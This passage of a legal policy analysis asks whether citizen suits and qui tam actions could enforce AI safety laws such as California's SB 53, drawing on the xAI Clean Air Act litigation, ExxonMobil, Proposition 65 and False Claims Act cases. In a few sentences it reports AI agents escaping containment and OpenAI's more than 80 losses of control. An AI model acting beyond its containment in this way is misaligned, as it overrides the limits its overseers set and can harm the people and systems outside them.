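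The U.S. Department of Justice gave national security as its reason. *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) relied on a declaration from the Pentagon's chief AI officer that xAI's Grok was one of only three models suitable for critical operations on secret and top-secret networks. He said that losing power or computing capacity would severely affect many of the military's tools. Mississippi's governor also opposed the suit. The department argued that the judge had no authority to review its reasons, so the case would have to end even if those reasons were bad.

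The Clean Air Act gives the head of the EPA the right to intervene. Kanu and Wittenberg (2026), in *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*, reported that the Justice Department added him to its defense of xAI in July to correct an apparent mistake.

In August the judge, Debra Brown, said during a telephone conference that she intended to deny the dismissal. On September 18, before she issued a written order, the government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas, arguing that her delay amounted to a refusal. xAI supported the appeal. The Fifth Circuit declined to pause the case because Brown had not yet ruled, and she later called the appeal premature.

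On October 19, Brown ruled that the EPA's administrator could join the case but could not end it. Four days later, the department filed a claim against the NAACP itself, asking her to declare that the suit "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States" (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). The claim is less aggressive than it looks, because Brown had told the government to file a pleading by that day if it wanted to take part, and the claim repeats the argument she had just rejected. It asks for the government's costs but not for damages.

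On October 30 Brown also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. She held that the plaintiffs had a right to sue under the act, that the turbines were not mobile sources, and that the citizen suit clause was constitutional. The state regulator had given xAI fair notice of its position, but that did not bind the court. She did not decide whether xAI broke the law, and no later ruling had been reported by early December.

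The holding about the regulator's letter also matters for AI, because a plaintiff in a citizen suit could have asked a judge whether OpenAI had read its safety framework correctly even if California's attorney general had privately told the company that it had.

### The Article II objection

In Article II of the Constitution, the Vesting Clause gives "the executive Power" to the President, and the Take Care Clause tells the President to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". The U.S. Department of Justice argues that this power includes deciding whom to sue for breaking federal law and whether to sue at all. On this view, a private group that sues after the President has decided against a case takes over a choice that belongs to the President.

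The department's best evidence is that any penalties the NAACP wins would go to the Treasury, and the people breathing the air would get nothing directly. The Supreme Court has described the power to seek such penalties as a typical executive power. In his dissent in *Laidlaw*, Justice Antonin Scalia said the law had turned Friends of the Earth into a "self-appointed mini-EPA". Justice Anthony Kennedy voted with the majority but wrote that citizen suits raised "difficult and fundamental questions" under Article II, which the Court should leave until a party raised them.

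The department accepts that Congress can let private people sue under civil rights and antitrust laws. Those plaintiffs usually want something for themselves, such as back pay or damages. The department also distinguishes qui tam suits, which face constitutional objections of their own, because they date back to the country's founding and the government can dismiss them. It says environmental citizen suits have no such history and that, on Brown's reading, the government cannot dismiss them.

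The department argues that the bar on citizen suits where the government is already prosecuting makes the constitutional problem worse, though the bar might seem to protect the President's authority. If the government can stop a citizen suit only by prosecuting the company, a President who wants to leave the company alone has to sue it to block the citizen suit.

The department asked Brown to avoid the constitutional question by reading the right to "intervene" as including a right to dismiss, rather than to strike down the clause. It cited *Gwaltney*, where the Supreme Court imagined the EPA ordering a polluter to comply and agreeing in return not to seek penalties. If citizens could then sue for those penalties, the EPA would struggle to make such deals. The department reasoned that citizens should be no freer to upset a decision to do nothing.

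xAI went further and argued that the clause itself is unconstitutional, because it puts the enforcement of federal law outside the executive branch. On that view a citizen suit would fail even if the government supported it.

A similar challenge is under way in Tennessee, where the Pacific Legal Foundation, a right-leaning law group, represents the town of Springfield in a sewage case. Phillis reports that this is the thirty-first suit the plaintiff, Tennessee Riverkeeper, has filed under the Clean Water Act since 2010. The foundation's lawyer, Sean Radomski, said that the government should be the one wielding this power because it is accountable to the people. The same argument supports leaving AI safety laws to elected attorneys general, but here it is a claim about what the Constitution requires, so if courts accepted it, no legislature could decide otherwise.

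### Judge Brown's answer

Brown wrote that Congress wanted citizens to be able to sue when regulators decline to, and that the government can block them only by diligently prosecuting the violator. According to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), she saw "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of the statute that let the government dismiss a citizen suit on its own. She treated the national security argument as irrelevant to the motion.

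The act's history gave Brown some further support. In 1990 Congress rejected an amendment that would have let the EPA take over a citizen's claim for penalties and end it. Brown said this showed, at most, that some members of that Congress thought the EPA did not already have the power.

She answered the constitutional argument by saying that the NAACP is not using the government's power at all. It sues in its own name and on its own behalf, and the penalties it wants would redress harm to itself. Vladeck had made much the same point in June about *Polansky* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let the government dismiss a qui tam suit over the objection of the whistleblower who brought it. In a qui tam suit the injury and most of the money belong to the government, so the government was ending its own claim, whereas the NAACP is suing over harm to its members' lungs.

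This answer depends heavily on *Laidlaw*. A penalty paid to the Treasury redresses harm to the NAACP only because it deters xAI from polluting, and the department has reserved the right to argue on appeal that *Laidlaw* was wrong to treat deterrence as redress. If the Supreme Court agreed, the plaintiffs would no longer have standing to seek penalties, and the penalties would look much more like a fine that only the government should collect.

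Vladeck also warns that the department's theory has no obvious limit. If the President's choice not to enforce a law overrides a private right to sue, he argues, then presidents could also end suits by victims of discrimination, defrauded investors and punished whistleblowers. The department's distinction between public penalties and personal compensation partly answers this objection. But that distinction fits badly with the department's position that the whole suit must be dismissed, because the NAACP is seeking an order to stop the pollution as well as penalties.

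Brown has the better reading of the statute, but the constitutional question is harder to predict. Although Vladeck writes that federal trial courts have uniformly upheld citizen suits against Article II challenges, the Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from Brown's court, is divided. When it considered the ExxonMobil case in 2024, eight judges joined an opinion expressing concern about private plaintiffs usurping the executive's role. Seven joined an opinion finding no Article II problem, and one of their three reasons was that the government supported the suit, which it does not do in the xAI case.

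Phillis found that four challenges to citizen suits were pending in federal courts in August. David Adelman, a law professor at the University of Texas, told him he would once have put their chance of success close to zero, but that the current Supreme Court made success "not implausible".

### What an AI citizen suit clause would need

The Article II objection applies only to federal law. If California added a citizen suit clause to SB 53, private plaintiffs would be enforcing a state law, and the President's power would not be at issue. Until 2004, California allowed broader private enforcement by letting anyone sue under its Unfair Competition Law.

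Congress could lower the risk by authorizing court orders but no penalties, which would remove the department's strongest argument. An order to contain agents that threaten a plaintiff's own servers is also similar to the personal relief that the department accepts in other private suits. But deterrence would be weaker, because a developer could ignore the rule until somebody sued and then comply at little expense.

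Proof is a bigger problem than the Constitution. Environmental plaintiffs can often prove a violation from public documents, but only some of SB 53's duties are like that:

| Duty | What a plaintiff would have to show | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within a water permit's limits | The reported discharge exceeds the permitted amount | The company's public reports |
| Get an air permit before building a plant | The plant needs a permit and has none | Public records and the plant itself |
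| Publish an AI safety framework | The document is missing or omits a required topic | The developer's website |
| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days | The incident qualifies, and the developer reported it late or never | Confidential files of the developer and the state |
| Follow the safety framework | The developer's conduct departs from its own wording | Mostly inside the company |

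The last duty matters most for safety and is the least like a permit. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex centered on ambiguous wording and on an ability OpenAI had no definitive test for. OpenAI was like a factory that had written its own permit, with a limit that applied only in conditions the factory had no sure way to measure.

A citizen suit clause could make safety frameworks worse, because AI developers write their own and could replace clear promises with vague ones to protect themselves from private plaintiffs. The public would then know less. A factory cannot loosen its permit in response to lawsuits, because a regulator writes it. The clause would therefore work better with minimum standards set by the state, such as those under discussion in California, or with rules from New York's new office.

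The standards would also have to be checkable by an outsider. A standard like "contain agents adequately" would lead to a long trial between experts. A rule against testing a model's hacking ability on a network with any route to the internet would be much easier to apply, because network records would usually show whether a developer had broken it. Somebody outside the company would still have to see those records. The yearly audits that Illinois will require could serve the same purpose as a factory's monitoring reports, if the public can read the parts about compliance.

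*Gwaltney* shows why the wording about past violations matters. The intrusion at Hugging Face was over before the public knew about it, so that incident alone would not support a suit under a clause written in the present tense. If each of OpenAI's more than 80 losses of control had broken a specific rule, it would be easier to argue that the problem was likely to recur. A developer could also use the notice period to rewrite the part of its framework that it had violated, then claim to be in compliance. A statute could prevent this by judging the developer's conduct under the framework in force when it occurred.

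Sixty days is a long time to wait to sue when AI agents are escaping containment. The Clean Water Act lets plaintiffs sue immediately after giving notice when the violation involves certain standards for toxic pollutants, and an AI statute could do the same for containment failures. The waiting period would be useful in slower disputes, because the attorney general would have to decide whether to act before it ended. If SB 53 had included a citizen-suit clause with 60 days' notice, the Midas Project could have sent its notice in February. By mid-April, either the state would have sued OpenAI or the group could have done so itself.

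## How environmental citizen suits have performed

Environmental groups have had a right to sue since the early 1970s, but they have used it against polluters far less often than their supporters hoped or their critics feared. The fullest count is in *Environmental Citizen Suits and the Inequities of Races to the Top* (Adelman and Reilly-Diakun, 2021). Adelman and Reilly-Diakun studied 5,612 environmental cases from the Justice Department's records for 2001 to 2016, after removing duplicates and abandoned cases. Most were against the federal government, and they estimated that only 18% fit the popular picture of a group suing a polluter.

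The department keeps poor records of suits in which it takes no part. It had listed 568 suits against polluters but recorded outcomes for only four. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun therefore also searched a database of court filings and found 1,252 such suits under the three main pollution statutes, or about 80 a year. The federal government issued about 2,500 orders a year against violators of the main pollution statutes, roughly 30 for every citizen suit. So few suits could hardly take over the government's enforcement policy, as critics had warned they would, and they could not make up for a negligent regulator.

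### Who sues polluters, and where

Environmental citizen suits are concentrated in a few states, where a few groups bring many of the cases. In a sample of court filings, California and Washington accounted for 40% of the suits against polluters. Only five states averaged more than three suits a year. The California Sportfishing Protection Alliance filed 40% of the California cases, and two other organizations filed 75% of Washington's.

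Texas had about five times as many permitted facilities as Washington, but Justice Department records show at most 24 pollution cases of all kinds there over 16 years, compared with 148 in Washington. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun found that the best predictors of a state's case count were the number of environmental organizations in the state and whether it was in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the West, which environmental groups consider sympathetic. They projected 49 pollution cases for a state in the top 15% by number of organizations, compared with 11 for the median state. The strictness of government enforcement made no detectable difference. Environmental groups sue close to where they are based, and most are based in states that already enforce the law fairly well.

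Plaintiffs must send a notice before suing under the Clean Water Act. *Organized Interests in Private Enforcement* (Gardner 2025) matched notices from 2003 to 2012 with court records. More than a third of the notices came from groups that had each sent at least 50. About a third of all notices led to a suit, and plaintiffs won or settled roughly half of those suits.

Gardner found some evidence that groups fill gaps in the EPA's enforcement. Where there were many groups, they sent more notices if the EPA had identified few violations. But sending a notice takes little effort, and the experienced groups were most likely to sue where the EPA had already imposed heavy penalties, perhaps because its investigations supplied the evidence. People who sent only one notice took no account of the EPA's activity or the politics of the local courts.

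May (2011) attributed one in three environmental citizen suits to companies, landowners, states and other unexpected plaintiffs, and wrote that regulated businesses bring the vast majority of suits under the hazardous waste laws. These businesses often want another company to pay for a cleanup. If legislators let "any person" enforce an AI safety law, rival developers could sue too.

Data from a longer period show little sign that environmental lawsuits are becoming more common. *What We Learned From 25,775 Environmental Lawsuits*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, covers federal cases since 1988, including those the government brings. In 2022, 415 of about 266,000 federal civil suits were environmental. The federal government won about 70% of the cases it brought, and advocacy groups won about half of theirs. The groups concentrated on land and wildlife in the West, while the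 government focused on waste and pollution in more industrial places.

Environmental groups may soon have more gaps in enforcement to fill. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Fears of EPA Enforcement Dip Spurs Groups to Act as Legal Hounds*, the EPA started fewer civil court cases in 2025 than in any year of the previous two decades, and its inspections fell by 36% from 2024.

### Money and lawyers

In the early 1980s, a citizen suit cost a group about $40,000 on average, and costs ranged from $4,000 to $200,000, according to an Environmental Law Institute estimate that Adelman and Reilly-Diakun cite. The average would be more than $120,000 in today's money. Between 2011 and 2016, the EPA spent over $540 million a year on enforcement. Earthjustice, one of the largest groups that litigate, spends around $50 million a year in total.

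Lawyers are also scarce. In letters Gardner found in the Sierra Club's archives, executive director Michael McCloskey told people in Louisiana that the club was asked to join "far more cases than we can reasonably manage". The club turned down some strong cases because they were too far from San Francisco.

Fee shifting helps plaintiffs less than its critics assume. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun found that environmental groups received a fee award in only 17% of their cases, and that the typical award shrank over the period they studied. But these figures come almost entirely from suits against the government. They assume that suits against companies have similar results, which is doubtful because many of those suits end in settlements that cover the plaintiff's legal costs without a judge awarding fees.

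Lawyers who defend businesses complain that suing is too cheap. In stormwater cases in California, the law firm Allen Matkins describes groups that find targets in a public database, send long notices built from a template and rely on the cost of a defense to extract a settlement. The firm counts more than 150 federal consent judgments (settlements that a judge approves) since 2010, or about ten a year, and says that many more disputes end in confidential payments. This complaint and the opposite one, that suing is too expensive, may both be accurate, because a suit costs little when the violation is listed in a public database and a great deal when it is not.

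### Effects on regulators and on pollution

Citizen suits could lead regulators to do less or more. *Private citizen suits and public enforcement* (Langpap and Shimshack, 2010) examined 54 Clean Water Act cases against publicly owned sewage plants and found that regulators responded to private suits by monitoring more but imposing significantly fewer sanctions. Because a badly run plant attracts both citizens and regulators, the study used differences between courts, which affect citizens' willingness to sue, to isolate the suits' effect.

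Regulators may have decided not to fine plants that already faced a private suit. With a small budget, that would be sensible if the suit succeeded, but it would weaken enforcement if the suit failed. The sample is also limited to public utilities, which may respond to penalties differently from companies with shareholders.

Few researchers have measured how the suits affect pollution itself. Legal Planet's *Of sewage spills and citizen suits* (2016) compares spill rates in California sewer systems that had and had not faced citizen enforcement between 1996 and mid-2015. Such a comparison can't easily establish cause, since groups tend to sue the systems that leak most and regulators may be pressing the same ones to improve. May credits citizen suits with bringing thousands of polluting facilities into compliance. That is plausible for individual facilities, but it leaves open how many would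 have complied anyway.

### Suits against agencies

Most environmental citizen suits challenge a government decision. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun classified cases from the Justice Department's data and found that 88% of those under the Clean Air Act were about the EPA's rules. A successful challenge to a rule can affect a whole industry, so a group with few lawyers may achieve more this way than by suing a single factory.

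*Reevaluating Environmental Citizen Suits in Theory and Practice* (Adelman and Glicksman, 2020) examined 15 years of suits against the federal government under the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes agencies study the environmental effects of their plans, and the Endangered Species Act, which protects threatened wildlife. It found little evidence that the suits compensated when an administration was lax about environmental protection or hostile to it. Plaintiffs filed about 80 suits a year under each statute, while more than 100,000 federal actions a year were potentially open to challenge.

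Suits over missed deadlines are an exception. The Endangered Species Act sets deadlines for the government to decide whether to protect a species. Between 2005 and 2015, plaintiffs filed 141 suits over late decisions, according to a Government Accountability Office study that Adelman and Reilly-Diakun describe. The plaintiffs won or settled about three-quarters of the suits, and the government completed 1,766 decisions as a result. These disputes were usually short because nobody could deny that the deadline had passed.

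The drawback was that the Fish and Wildlife Service, which handles most of these decisions, postponed other work. Critics often blame such delays on outsiders setting an agency's priorities. But the researchers Biber and Brosi compared the species and found that those in citizens' petitions and suits were under greater biological threat than those the agency had picked itself.

SB 53 creates a similar duty. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly anonymized report on critical safety incidents. If it failed to, an outsider could ask a state court to order the report without proving anything about how a developer runs its models.

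### *Environment Texas v. ExxonMobil*

Suing a company can take far longer, even when it admits the violations. Environment Texas and the Sierra Club sued ExxonMobil in December 2010 over its complex in Baytown, Texas, on behalf of members who lived, worked or spent time nearby. The complex is the largest petroleum and petrochemical site in the United States, and some homes are about 2,000 yards from its fence.

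According to an opinion by seven judges in the Fifth Circuit's *Environment Texas Citizen Lobby v. ExxonMobil Corporation* (2024), the complex had violated its air permits more than once a day on average for eight years, releasing nearly 10 million pounds of pollutants illegally. State rules made the company document its violations, and it agreed that the plaintiffs' spreadsheets of them were correct. The trial still took 13 days and involved 25 witnesses and 1,148 exhibits. The case then went back and forth between the trial judge and the appeals court:

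| Year | Decision | Days of violation that counted | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | The trial judge finds that very few violations are open to a citizen suit | A few | $0 |
| 2017 | The same judge, after the appeals court rejects that reading | 16,386 | $19.95 million |
| 2021 | The same judge, after a second appeal | 3,651 | $14.25 million |
| 2024 | The full appeals court affirms | 3,651 | $14.25 million |

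The number of days fell from 16,386 to 3,651 because of standing, regardless of whether ExxonMobil had broken the law on the other days. In the second appeal, two of the three judges held that the plaintiffs needed standing for each violation, so the plaintiffs had to link their members' injuries to particular emissions. They could do so for only 22% of the days. ExxonMobil argued that the correct number was 40 days.

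The full Fifth Circuit then heard the case and, a year and a half later, issued an unsigned opinion of about a page. The court said that "justice delayed is justice denied" and that it would not have agreed to rehear the case if it had known how long this would take. Nine of the 17 judges voted to affirm the 2021 judgment. Jaffe (2024), in *The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Really Doesn't Want to Decide Who*, worked out that only one of the 17 preferred that judgment, while seven wanted to restore the larger penalty from 2017. The court therefore affirmed the judgment without deciding how plaintiffs should connect injuries to emissions.

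The Supreme Court refused to hear ExxonMobil's appeal on June 30, 2025, according to the Sierra Club. The suit had lasted fourteen and a half years. OpenAI was founded about five years into the suit and released ChatGPT in the suit's twelfth year.

The penalty is the largest ever in a Clean Air Act citizen suit, according to the Harris County Attorney (2025). It comes to about $3,900 for each day of violation that counted. ExxonMobil earned $33.7 billion in 2024, so it made that amount in less than four hours. The plaintiffs receive none of the penalty. They had asked for their legal fees, but the defendant owes fees only if the plaintiff wins, so somebody had to finance the work until then.

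### Proposition 65

When Congress wrote the Clean Water Act, some supporters wanted to let citizens keep part of the fines, as relators do in qui tam suits. Congress left that out, according to Gardner. California's voters did allow this in 1986, when they passed Proposition 65. It requires businesses with at least ten employees to warn people before exposing them to chemicals the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. The list now has about 900 entries.

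Anyone may enforce the law "in the public interest", without having been injured, if no public prosecutor takes up the case within 60 days of a notice. Penalties can reach $2,500 a day for each violation. The private enforcer keeps a quarter of the penalty and the state gets the rest. A winning plaintiff can also recover legal fees. The plaintiff has to show that the business knowingly exposed people to a listed chemical without a warning. A business that claims the amount was too small to matter has to prove it.

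These rules produce far more cases than the federal environmental statutes do. The California attorney general's settlement reports for 2015 to 2017 list about 600 to 750 private settlements a year, with a combined value of $26 million to $30 million a year. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of the money went to lawyers' fees and costs. The average settlement was around $40,000, less than many businesses would spend defending themselves.

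Critics call this a shakedown, and some judges have agreed. *Consumer Defense Group v. Rental Housing Industry Members* (2006) was about missing warnings at apartment buildings, including warnings about car exhaust in parking areas. A California appeals court rejected a settlement that would have paid the plaintiffs' lawyers $540,000, and suggested that their work was worth almost nothing.

The legislature has tried to discourage weak cases. Since 2001, a plaintiff alleging a missing warning has had to certify that a qualified expert reviewed the facts. Since 2013, a business accused of certain minor violations, such as a missing sign about exhaust in a parking garage, has been able to end the matter by correcting the problem within 14 days and paying $500.

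Proposition 65 is mainly meant to reduce exposure to harmful chemicals, so the share of money going to lawyers is a poor measure of whether it works. Many businesses would rather remove a chemical than print a cancer warning on their product. In 2006 the attorney general and two private groups reached an agreement with dozens of retailers and suppliers to limit lead in costume jewelry, and later that year the legislature wrote similar limits into law. Researchers from the Silent Spring Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed people at 32 businesses and reported in 2025 that most said Proposition 65 had led them to reformulate products. The sample is small, and the answers do not separate the effect of private suits from that of public suits or of the chemical list itself.

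The law has also produced many useless warnings. Businesses can be sued for failing to warn but rarely for warning too much, so parking garages and hotels across California post cancer warnings. An AI law that let private plaintiffs sue over missing warnings would probably have the same result, and every model would carry a warning about catastrophe that users ignore. Such a law might also conflict with the First Amendment. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit barred California from requiring a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because the state could not make companies endorse a scientifically disputed claim, and estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are even more disputed.

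### Which of these conditions AI safety duties share

Plaintiffs have filed more than five suits against polluters under the Clean Water Act for each one under the Clean Air Act. The two laws' citizen suit clauses are nearly the same, so the difference in filings comes mostly from what a plaintiff has to prove. Coplan's *Citizen Litigants Citizen Regulators* lists a clear standard, easy proof and companies' own monitoring reports among the features that favor suits under the Clean Water Act. Air permits are more complicated, and violations are harder for outsiders to verify.

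A departure from an AI safety framework would be harder to prove than most air violations, because the company holds most of the evidence. Even though ExxonMobil had to document its own violations, the suit against it took more than fourteen years. Good faith can help excuse a false statement under SB 53, though it is no defense to violating a water permit.

Proposition 65 addresses the problem of hidden evidence by shifting the burden of proof to the defendant. Under a comparable AI rule, a plaintiff might only have to show that a developer had released a model in its own "high" risk category, and the developer would have to prove that the promised safeguards were in place. The Midas Project could have met its burden with OpenAI's public statements. Cheap settlements would be less of a danger than under Proposition 65, since SB 53's large developers can afford to defend themselves.

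In federal court, injury would also be harder to show than it was at Baytown, where even the plant's neighbors could link their injuries to only some of the violations. California could avoid that problem in its own courts by letting people sue without showing injury, as its voters did with Proposition 65.

The small number of frontier developers would make private enforcement easier. Eighty suits a year are very few for hundreds of thousands of permitted polluters, but they would be more than enough for perhaps a dozen large AI developers. Many of those developers are headquartered in California, where environmental groups already file the most suits, so the scarcity of citizen suits in places like Texas would matter much less for AI. Two or three specialized groups could watch the whole industry if they had access to the evidence.

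## Qui tam suits

The people with the best access to that evidence work for the developers, and a qui tam statute pays them to take it to the government. The main American example is the False Claims Act, which Congress passed during the Civil War because contractors were cheating the Union Army, and strengthened in 1986. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 per claim.

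The False Claims Act protects the government's money, so it applies to AI safety only when a developer sells to the government. But it has been used in its modern form for almost forty years, and a legislature could also allow qui tam suits to enforce a law like SB 53.

### From sealed complaint to payment

The relator, the private person who brings the suit, files the complaint in secret and serves it only on the Justice Department, together with a written summary of the evidence. The department has 60 days to investigate, but judges can extend this period for good cause, often for a year or more. In the meantime, the department can demand documents and testimony from the company to fill gaps in what the relator knows before anyone has to argue the case in public. Plaintiffs in environmental citizen suits do not get this help from the government.

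If the department joins the case, or "intervenes", it takes the lead in running it. If it declines, the relator may continue alone. The relator receives 15 to 25% of the money if the department joined and 25 to 30% if it did not, and the government keeps the rest. A losing defendant also pays the relator's legal fees.

Some of the act's rules favor people who know things the public does not. A court normally has to dismiss a suit that repeats what the news media or federal reports have already revealed, unless the relator has independent knowledge that adds to it. The Midas Project would have had trouble with this rule because it compared OpenAI's framework with the company's own public statements. Only the first person to sue over a particular fraud can be the relator, so an insider who waits may get nothing.

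### The government's power to end a case

Jesse Polansky, a doctor, sued a company that advised hospitals on billing, alleging that it helped them overcharge Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. The government declined to join the suit. After years of litigation, it decided the possible recovery was not worth the burden of producing documents and asked the judge to dismiss the case over Polansky's objection. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources, Inc.* (2023), eight of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the government may join late and then seek dismissal, and that the judge must grant it in "all but the most exceptional cases".

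The Justice Department seldom used this power until 2018, when the internal Granston memo encouraged its lawyers to seek dismissal of cases that did not fit the government's priorities. RACmonitor's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Government Dismissal of Cases Brought by Corporate Whistleblower* describes one result, the dismissal of a limited liability company's suit against the drugmakers Eli Lilly and Bayer. The department is skeptical of such "professional" relators.

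The closest analogue to a suit over AI testing is a case about a vaccine trial, *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*. According to Willett's (2026) opinion for the Fifth Circuit, Ventavia was a contractor that ran three of the sites where Pfizer tested its COVID-19 vaccine. In September 2020 it hired Brook Jackson to help direct the trials. Within about two weeks she had told her supervisors that the sites were breaking the trial's rules and recommended pausing enrollment. She also reported the problems to the Food and Drug Administration, and Ventavia fired her the same day.

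Jackson filed a sealed complaint in January 2021. She later alleged that Pfizer had given the regulator fabricated or manipulated data, that the regulator would not have authorized the vaccine if it had known, and that the government had therefore paid for doses because of fraud. The government declined to join the case and later asked the court to dismiss it. It argued that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden several agencies with requests for documents. On November 13, 2026, the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal.

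An engineer who accused a developer of faking safety tests before selling a model to the Pentagon could lose in the same way, even with good evidence, if the government said the suit conflicted with defense policy. The NAACP's case against xAI would probably be over if it had been brought under the False Claims Act. It has survived a similar request because Judge Brown read the Clean Air Act as giving the government no power to dismiss.

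Jackson also lost her claim that Ventavia had fired her in retaliation. The act protects employees who try to stop fraud on the government, and the courts held that she had not adequately alleged that she was doing this or that Ventavia knew she was. A worker who complains that tests are unsafe may therefore need a different law, such as SB 53's whistleblower protections.

### Standing without a personal injury

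Jonathan Stevens, a former lawyer for Vermont's environmental agency, alleged that the agency had overstated to the EPA the hours its staff worked on federally funded projects. None of the money was his, and the Supreme Court held in 2000 that the prospect of a share of the recovery did not by itself give him standing, because someone who had merely bet on the outcome of a case would have the same kind of interest.

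The Supreme Court's *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* relied instead on an old rule about assignment. If one business sells an unpaid debt to another, the buyer can sue for it, although only the seller suffered the loss. The Court reasoned that the False Claims Act assigns part of the government's damages claim to the relator, so the government's injury is enough for both of them. It found confirmation in the long history of qui tam suits in England and the American colonies. (Stevens still lost, because the Court held that relators cannot use the act against a state.)

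Because the government assigns its claim to the relator, the relator does not have to show that a model will probably hurt anyone in particular. Hunt, the AI safety advocate in Hawaii, failed to show this and lost. But the government must have an injury to assign, and in *Stevens* that injury was a loss of money.

### What the suits have recovered

Relators filed 31 qui tam suits in fiscal year 1987 and a record 1,297 in fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics*. The number of cases that the department started without a relator rose only from 340 to 401 between those years. Qui tam suits account for 71% of the $85.7 billion in settlements and judgments over the whole period.

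| Fiscal year | New qui tam suits | Settlements and judgments where the government joined | Settlements and judgments where it declined | Relators' shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–2025 | 18,253 | $53.1 billion | $7.9 billion | $10.0 billion |
| 2024 | 980 | $2.3 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 2025 | 1,297 | $3.1 billion | $2.3 billion | $0.3 billion |

Until 2025, cases the government had declined produced only a tenth of the qui tam money. They produced 43% of it in 2025, but most of that is a single verdict of about $1.6 billion against Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026) reports that Janssen has appealed and that the government has not collected anything. Relators get their share only when the defendant pays, which helps explain why they received so little that year.

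One declined case did bring in $900 million, which the drugmaker Biogen paid in 2022 to settle a former employee's allegation that it had paid kickbacks to doctors. The employee had pursued the case for a decade, mostly without the Justice Department, and received about $250 million.

About 70% of the money recovered came from cases in which the Department of Health and Human Services was the main client, and 9% came from cases for the Department of Defense. Relators filed only 41 defense suits in 2025, less than half as many as in 1995. A suit over an AI contract would resemble these defense suits more than the Medicare cases that make up most of the statistics.

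### Case quality, deterrence and cost

The department's totals don't show how many suits fail. David Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, studied this in more than 4,000 qui tam suits and published his results between 2012 and 2014. The department joined roughly a quarter of the suits. About nine in ten of the suits it joined ended with a recovery, compared with about one in ten of those it declined.

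The department may be good at picking strong cases, but its decision also changes a case's prospects. A hospital that depends on Medicare has good reason to settle once the government joins, and many relators give up when it declines. Both effects are probably large, so the success rates overstate how well the department identifies strong cases. Engstrom also found that law firms with more experience of qui tam suits did better than newcomers, which suggests that the specialists were not mainly filing weak cases in bulk.

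The best evidence of deterrence comes from Jetson Leder-Luis, an economist at Boston University, who compared Medicare spending before and after several groups of large whistleblower cases. In one group, hospitals had kept patients overnight after a spinal procedure that most could have had as outpatients. He estimated that cases with about $1.9 billion in settlements saved Medicare nearly $19 billion over five years, because other providers changed their billing too.

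That ten-to-one ratio would not carry over to AI safety. Leder-Luis studied large, successful cases, and he could use Medicare's records to count the suspect bills and track their decline. Nobody has comparable records of skipped safety tests or escaped agents.

Screening thousands of suits takes a large staff. The department's civil fraud section has more than 150 lawyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026). Last year's new suits averaged almost nine per lawyer, on top of older cases, although federal prosecutors around the country share the work. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that cases the department joined took a median of about three years.

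Relators have received about 16% of qui tam recoveries since 1987, while lawyers took most of the settlement money under Proposition 65. But this comparison makes the False Claims Act look better than it should, because the 16% excludes the fees defendants pay to relators' lawyers and to their own. There seems to be no reliable public total for either kind of fee. A weak suit can be expensive even if the relator loses, as the government argued when it asked to dismiss the cases of Polansky and Jackson.

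### *Zafirov* and the Appointments Clause

Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor in Florida, sued her employer and several related companies in 2019, alleging that they had given Medicare false diagnosis codes to increase the payments they received. The government declined to join. In February 2024, the defendants argued that the qui tam provisions violated Article II of the Constitution. Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle agreed that September and dismissed the case. She was the first trial judge to hold that the provisions violated the Appointments Clause.

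The Appointments Clause requires the President to appoint "officers of the United States" with the Senate's consent, though Congress can let the President alone, a court or a department head appoint lesser officers. Under the Supreme Court's test, an officer exercises significant federal authority and occupies a "continuing position" established by law. Mizelle held that suing in the government's name was significant authority. She also held that the "office of relator" continued to exist even when no one occupied it.

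The Eleventh Circuit reversed the district court on September 1, 2026, in *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*, addressing only whether a relator holds a continuing position, as an officer must. The court compared relators to a nineteenth-century surgeon who examined applicants for military pensions. He earned a fee for each examination and might do fifty in a year or none, and the Supreme Court had held that he was not an officer. A relator similarly works on one case, is paid once and only if it succeeds, and has no successor after dropping out.

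The court did not decide whether relators exercise significant authority. It also sent the defendants' arguments under the Take Care and Vesting Clauses back to Mizelle. These arguments concern how much control the President must have over people who enforce federal law. Akerman's *Control Was the Question, Continuity Was the Answer* (2026) says this issue came up repeatedly at oral argument but played almost no part in the decision.

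The government's power to dismiss qui tam suits is the best reason to think that the President has enough control over them, so Jackson's defeat helps the statute's defenders. Willett described the claims as "the Government's to control", even after a private citizen has brought them. But a relator can start a suit without permission and can pursue it for a decade after the government declines to take it over.

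Two other appeals courts are considering whether the qui tam provisions are constitutional. In the Third Circuit, Janssen is challenging both the provisions and the $1.64 billion verdict. The court heard argument in March 2026 and then appointed a mediator, according to Morrison Foerster, so the case could settle before the court rules on the provisions. In the Fifth Circuit, a Texas medical practice that lost a Medicare fraud trial is making the same constitutional arguments. The full Fifth Circuit upheld the provisions in 2001, but two of its current judges wrote in 2025 that they doubted that decision. Neither court appears to have ruled by early December.

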